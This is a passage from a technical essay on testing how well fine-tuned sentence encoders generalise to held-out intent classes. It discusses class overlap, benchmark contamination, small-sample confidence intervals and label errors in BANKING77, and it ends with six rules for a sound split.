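Intents have the same problem. In *Redwood*, Larson and Leach (2022) call an overlap in meaning between a new intent and an existing one a collision. For example, HWU64 and CLINC150 both contain requests about alarms. Larson and Leach merged 13 datasets into one with 451 intents, and found that a classifier gets worse if developers add new data without resolving the collisions. Similarly, many of the "emerging" slots in the SNIPS and ATIS tests were already in the training data.

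A held-out class can also overlap partly with a training class. *DialogVCS* (2023) describes an assistant that has an intent for playing music and later gains one for playing music on repeat and another for playing media of any kind. If the training examples for "play music" include requests to repeat a song, a later test on "play music on repeat" may show a drop, as it might when lost and stolen cards share the label "card". But if the held-out intent duplicates a training intent, the encoder has already built a cluster for it and the gain will look too large. Neither result shows how well the encoder handles classes that were absent from training.

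Intent names are often too short or vague to reveal such overlaps, so the tester should compare messages as well. The tester can use an encoder that is not part of the experiment to find the training messages closest to each held-out class, then have a person read the closest pairs. The tester can then put overlapping classes on the same side of the split or score them separately.

### Encoders that have already met the dataset

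The standard intent datasets have been public for years, and developers of general encoders often train on public data. BANKING77, for example, is part of the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB), a widely used collection of tests for text encoders. An encoder trained on BANKING77's labelled messages has already seen examples of all 77 intents, including any that a researcher later holds out as test classes.

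Chung, Kerboua and colleagues (2025), in *Maintaining MTEB*, describe a zero-shot score that tells users how much of the benchmark an encoder has trained on:

z = 1 − (benchmark datasets in the encoder's training data) / (all benchmark datasets)

An encoder that has trained on two of 40 datasets scores 0.95. On the English benchmark, e5-mistral-7b-instruct, an encoder built on a large language model, also scores 0.95.

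Chung and colleagues call the score a "coarse estimate". An encoder that scores 0.95 has still trained on 5 per cent of the benchmark's datasets, which may include the one being used for a test, such as BANKING77. The score also leaves out related datasets, so an encoder trained on CLINC150 would still count as untrained for a test on HWU64. It also depends on developers disclosing their training data. MTEB's public ranking at first showed only encoders with a perfect score or with unknown training data. Users objected that this hid good encoders whose developers had been honest about their training data, and the maintainers dropped the filter.

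An encoder that has already trained on the test intents has an unfair advantage over encoders that haven't. This exposure also raises the encoder's score before fine-tuning, which leaves less room for a gain. Some of the small gains over strong frozen encoders could therefore be underestimates, although a good encoder without any exposure would also leave little room for improvement.

#### Gains that stay within one benchmark

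Removing exact copies of the test items from the training data does not remove semantic duplicates, which pose the same problems in different words. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open language model, and found at least one semantic duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming tasks. Seven commonly used filtering methods together removed only 0.57 per cent of the MBPP duplicates.

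They then fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the items in a benchmark and tested it on both halves. They also tested it on a related benchmark as a control. The table gives the change in accuracy, in points:

| Training data | Same half | Other half | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (reasoning problems), exact copies | +21.9 | +21.3 | −0.6 |
| MuSR, semantic duplicates | +21.5 | +21.9 | +1.5 |
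| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles), exact copies | +11.5 | +6.5 | −0.6 |
| ZebraLogic, paraphrases | +2.3 | −0.7 | −0.8 |
| MBPP, exact copies | +16.6 | +2.4 | −6.1 |
| MBPP, semantic duplicates | +8.7 | +7.2 | +11.7 |

On MuSR, the model improved as much on items with no duplicates in its training data as on items with duplicates. Training on texts that were merely similar to MuSR items had almost no effect. Spiesberger and colleagues also tested a more realistic number of duplicates, with four of each item from one half of MuSR in 10,000 training examples. In three models, this raised accuracy on the other half by 10 to 11 points over training without duplicates.

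They call this shallow generalisation because the gains mostly stayed within the benchmark. The controls are weak evidence that they did. Olmo 3 scored 28 per cent on the MuSR control, where guessing would score about 24, and the control for the logic puzzles consists of science questions. The best-matched control, for MBPP, is another set of programming problems, and the semantic duplicates helped even more on it than on MBPP itself.

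The study tested models that generate answers, so it does not directly measure the effect on sentence encoders. But a held-out class split within one dataset has the same structure. If half of BANKING77's intents are used for training and the rest for testing, both halves share a source, a style and labelling habits. An encoder could improve on the held-out intents by adapting to these shared features, and the gain might vanish on another bank's messages. Zhang and colleagues avoided this in their few-shot experiments by training on CLINC150 and testing on other datasets. A tester can report both the gain on held-out intents from the training dataset and the gain on a second dataset, but the encoder needs to already do clearly better than chance on the second.

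#### Base models that recite test sets

Many newer encoders start from a large language model, whose developers may disclose little about its training text. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports a direct check for leaked test items. The tester gives a base model (one that has only been pre-trained) a few solved examples and one test question, then lets it keep writing after it answers. If it writes out other questions from the same test set with their answers, it must have learned them in training, because none of them was in the input.

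ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96 per cent of the programming problems in HumanEval and 85 per cent of the questions in OpenBookQA, a science test. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9 per cent of the HumanEval problems and none of the OpenBookQA questions. When the study marked every leaked item as wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first to last among four models. DeepSeek's average fell by 1.5 points. The adjustment is harsh, since a model might have solved some leaked items without having seen them.

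None of the 20 benchmarks is an intent dataset, so the leak rates do not apply to BANKING77 or CLINC150, but the same method would work on them. A tester could give the base model a few labelled BANKING77 messages and check whether it continues with others from the dataset. Reproducing them would be strong evidence that the model was trained on the dataset, but failing to reproduce them would not rule it out, because a model can learn from a text without being able to reproduce it.

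#### Why rewording the test does not settle it

In *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)*, Frank and Afli (2026) used a language model to rewrite test texts in eight ways, such as paraphrase, expansion and translation. They measured how far the scores of 11 encoders fell on 19 English datasets, including BANKING77. If an encoder had done well by memorising the original wording, its scores should fall more on datasets it had trained on than on others.

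The average drop was 8.84 points for the 157 combinations of encoder and dataset with no known overlap, and a similar 8.35 points for the 33 with known overlap. Frank and Afli caution that the overlap records, which come from MTEB, cannot rule out undocumented exposure.

The result makes memorised wording a less likely explanation for the gain, but it is weak evidence about whether the encoder already knew the classes. An encoder that has learned BANKING77's intents will probably place a paraphrased question about a lost card near the other questions about lost cards, so its advantage would survive the rewriting even though the class was not new to it. Testing for that kind of exposure requires new classes. The bank's unpublished messages would be better than any public dataset, provided that some of their intents have no public counterpart.

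### Near and distant classes

Two clean splits of one dataset can differ greatly in difficulty, as in Few-NERD's two entity-type tasks. A random split of HWU64 may put one alarm intent in the training set and another in the test set. *ProtAugment* (2021) instead keeps all the intents of a domain on the same side of the split, which leaves an average of 24.6 of the 64 intents for testing. BANKING77 has only one domain, so every split tests fairly close classes.

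A single held-out score therefore describes generalisation at only one distance between old and new classes, and testers often have not measured that distance. Graded tests make it explicit. De Lange, Decorte and Van Hautte (2025), in *Unified Work Embeddings*, used three levels to test an encoder for job titles and skills. They trained it with a version of InfoNCE on skills from ESCO, a European classification of skills and occupations. The positives for each skill were job titles that require it, sentences from job advertisements, and other names for it.

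At the first level, only the set of possible answers is new. The encoder must rank ESCO's standard occupation names for a given skill, after training only on the messier titles in job advertisements. At the second level, the task is new too. In one test the encoder matches advertised titles to standard occupations, and in another it finds related skills, although no training pair linked two titles or two related skills. At the third level, both the skills and the job titles come from another taxonomy, either the American O\*NET or Singapore's SkillsFuture.

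The scores are mean average precision. This measure takes, for each correct answer, the share of correct answers among everything ranked at or above it, then averages those shares. MPNet is the encoder De Lange and colleagues started from, and it already had broad contrastive training. Qwen3-8B is a general encoder with 73 times as many parameters.

| What is new | MPNet | After training | Qwen3-8B |
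|---|---|---|---|
| Answers: occupations for a skill | 29.0 | 37.3 | 32.7 |
| Task: occupation for an advertised title | 32.9 | 39.3 | 35.3 |
| Task: related skills | 10.1 | 10.4 | 13.0 |
| Taxonomy: O\*NET | – | 35.1 | 25.7 |
| Taxonomy: SkillsFuture | – | 19.6 | 17.5 |

Training added 8.3 points with new answers, 6.4 on one new task and almost nothing on the other. Any one of these tests alone could therefore have shown a large gain or almost none. Not all of the gain comes from contrastive training, because the finished system also compares texts token by token, which added about 1.5 points on average in a separate experiment. But in another experiment without that step, training only on pairs of skills and job titles still improved how well the system matched titles to occupations by 4.6 points.

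The levels don't form a simple scale of difficulty. The trained encoder led Qwen3-8B by 9.4 points on O\*NET, supposedly the hardest level, but trailed it on related skills. One likely reason is that a new taxonomy can still contain familiar classes. O\*NET and ESCO both describe the ordinary labour market, so many of their occupations must be the same under slightly different names. Reporting Familiarity, or a similar measure, at each level would show how new the classes are. De Lange and colleagues give no MPNet score for the two new taxonomies, so these tests compare finished systems and do not isolate the gain from training.

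For the bank, comparable levels would be a new intent about cards, a set of intents about mortgages, and another company's messages with that company's own list of intents. The found-card intent belongs to the first level, so the bank could not infer from a good result there what to expect when it starts offering mortgages.

### Twenty classes are a small sample

A test on 20 held-out intents may use thousands of messages, but it is a sample of only 20 intents. Suppose fine-tuning raises accuracy by 5 points on average, and the gain varies across the intents with a standard deviation of 6 points. The standard error of the average gain is 6/√20, or about 1.34 points. For a sample of 20, the 95 per cent confidence interval extends 2.09 standard errors either side of the average, so it is 5 ± 2.8 points.

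The interval shrinks slowly as the number of classes grows:

| Held-out classes | 95 per cent interval, in points |
|---|---|
| 2, as in the SNIPS slot test | ± 54 |
| 10 | ± 4.3 |
| 20 | ± 2.8 |
| 27, as in the usual BANKING77 split | ± 2.4 |
| 77, all of BANKING77 | ± 1.4 |
| 150, all of CLINC150 | ± 1.0 |

More test messages per class cannot remove this uncertainty, because they only make the estimate of each class's gain more precise. Suppose fine-tuning corrects the predictions for 15 per cent of the messages and turns correct predictions into wrong ones for 5 per cent. With 40 test messages per intent, as in BANKING77, noise within the classes widens the interval for 20 intents from 2.8 to 4.3 points. The interval would be 3.0 points with 400 messages per intent and 2.8 with a million.

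This makes small contrastive gains look less certain. Zhang and colleagues' contrastive regulariser gained 1.3 to 3.1 points on BANKING77, but every run used the same 77 intents. If the gain varied between intents by 6 points, the interval would be ± 1.4, so a gain of 3.1 points would be clearly above zero but 1.3 would not. The variation may well be smaller because the change is modest, but only results for each intent could show that.

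Averaging over many episodes can make a test look far more precise than it is. If accuracy has a standard deviation of 8 points across episodes, the average of 600 episodes has a 95% interval of ± 0.6. That interval reflects the uncertainty in measuring accuracy on the 27 intents in the test set, but not how much accuracy would change with a different 27. Repeating the random split helps, but five splits of BANKING77 need 135 test intents and the dataset has only 77, so the test sets overlap and the five results are not independent.

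Frank and Afli address the same problem for datasets. They run each test with three random seeds, average the three results for each dataset, and then apply a statistical test that counts each dataset once. The equivalent for a class split is to average each class's gain over all runs and episodes, then compute the interval over classes. When the tester holds out whole domains, intents within a domain may rise and fall together, so counting each domain once is safer. HWU64 then has at most 21 independent units instead of 64.

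Even this interval assumes that the classes are a random sample of the ones that matter, and that the gain on one class does not depend on the others. The second assumption is doubtful for intents. For example, messages about found cards are easy to classify if the alternatives are mortgages and exchange rates, but much harder if lost cards are among them. Clustering scores depend on the whole set of classes, so a tester using them has to repeat the entire test on different sets.

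### Wrong and ambiguous labels

Annotators disagree more often when classes are finer. After their classifier did unexpectedly badly on several intents, Ying and Thomas (2022), in *Label Errors in BANKING77*, used two automatic methods to look for label errors in the 10,003 training messages.

One method, confident learning, trains a classifier on part of the data, applies it to the rest, and flags messages whose label looks unlikely given how often the classifier confuses each pair of labels. It flagged 965 messages. The other method looked for pairs of messages with different labels and a cosine similarity above 0.85, and flagged 590 messages. Only 127 messages were on both lists, so together the methods flagged 1,428, or 14 per cent of the data.

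Some of the examples are mislabelled. "Can you tell me the status of my new card?" is labelled "lost or stolen card", and "how many days processing new card?" is labelled "contactless not working". Others are ambiguous. "How long will it take for me to get my card?" is labelled "card arrival", but a nearly identical question is labelled "card delivery estimate", and no encoder could reliably separate the two.

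The 14 per cent are suspected errors, because nobody checked the messages by hand. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used confident learning to flag likely label errors in ten well-known test sets, then asked people to check them. Only 51 per cent of the flagged labels were wrong. If the same share applied to BANKING77, about 7 per cent of its training labels would be wrong. This estimate is rough, since the ten test sets cover images and sound as well as text, and the similarity method may be more or less reliable than confident learning.

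When Ying and Thomas removed all the flagged messages, a classifier's accuracy rose from 88.2 to 92.4 per cent, and the adjusted Rand index of a clustering rose from 0.634 to 0.686. These gains overstate the damage from wrong labels. Both methods flag messages that are hard to place from their embeddings, and Ying and Thomas used the same sentence encoder to flag messages and to test the effect of removing them. Removing hard messages would raise the scores even if every label were right.

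Wrong labels usually make a real gain look smaller. If 7 per cent of the test labels are wrong, even a perfect classifier scores about 93 per cent, and a true gain of 5 points is measured as roughly 4.7. The effect is larger in few-shot tests because the read-out relies on so few examples. With five labelled examples per intent, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.93⁵, or 30 per cent. When one is wrong, nearest neighbour will assign some messages to the wrong intent however good the embeddings are.

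Label errors can also leave examples of a held-out class in the training data. If "card arrival" is held out and "lost or stolen card" is a training intent, the question about the status of a new card stays in the training data under the wrong label, like the held-out entities in Few-NERD. The same happens to more questions when "card arrival" is held out and "card delivery estimate" is not.

Changing the original labels would make new scores incomparable with old ones, which gives researchers a reason to keep them. *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (2024) mentions the criticism of BANKING77 and uses the original data for this reason. A tester can avoid the conflict by reporting scores with both the original labels and manually corrected ones. Automatic filtering is a poor substitute for manual correction, especially if the filter uses one of the encoders being compared, since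 it would remove the messages that are difficult for that encoder.

### Specification of a sound split

A split that avoids these faults could follow six rules:

1. Use messages that the encoder cannot have trained on, such as a company's unpublished logs or text written after the encoder's release. If only public datasets are available, state which of them each encoder has trained on.
2. Have two people label the test messages independently. Correct the errors, and merge any intents that the two cannot tell apart.
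3. Look for overlapping classes by name and by message, and keep them on the same side of the split. Remove the messages of held-out classes from all training text, including unlabelled text.
4. Test at three distances: new intents in a known domain, a new domain, and a new dataset with its own list of intents. Report each result separately, along with a measure of how similar the test classes are to the training classes.
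5. Rotate the split until every class has been in the test set once. If gains vary by 6 points between classes, an interval of ± 1 point takes about 140 classes at each distance.
6. Compare the encoder before and after fine-tuning on the same messages, with the baselines and equal tuning that any fair test needs. Average each class's gain over runs and episodes, then compute the interval over classes, or over domains if whole domains were held out.
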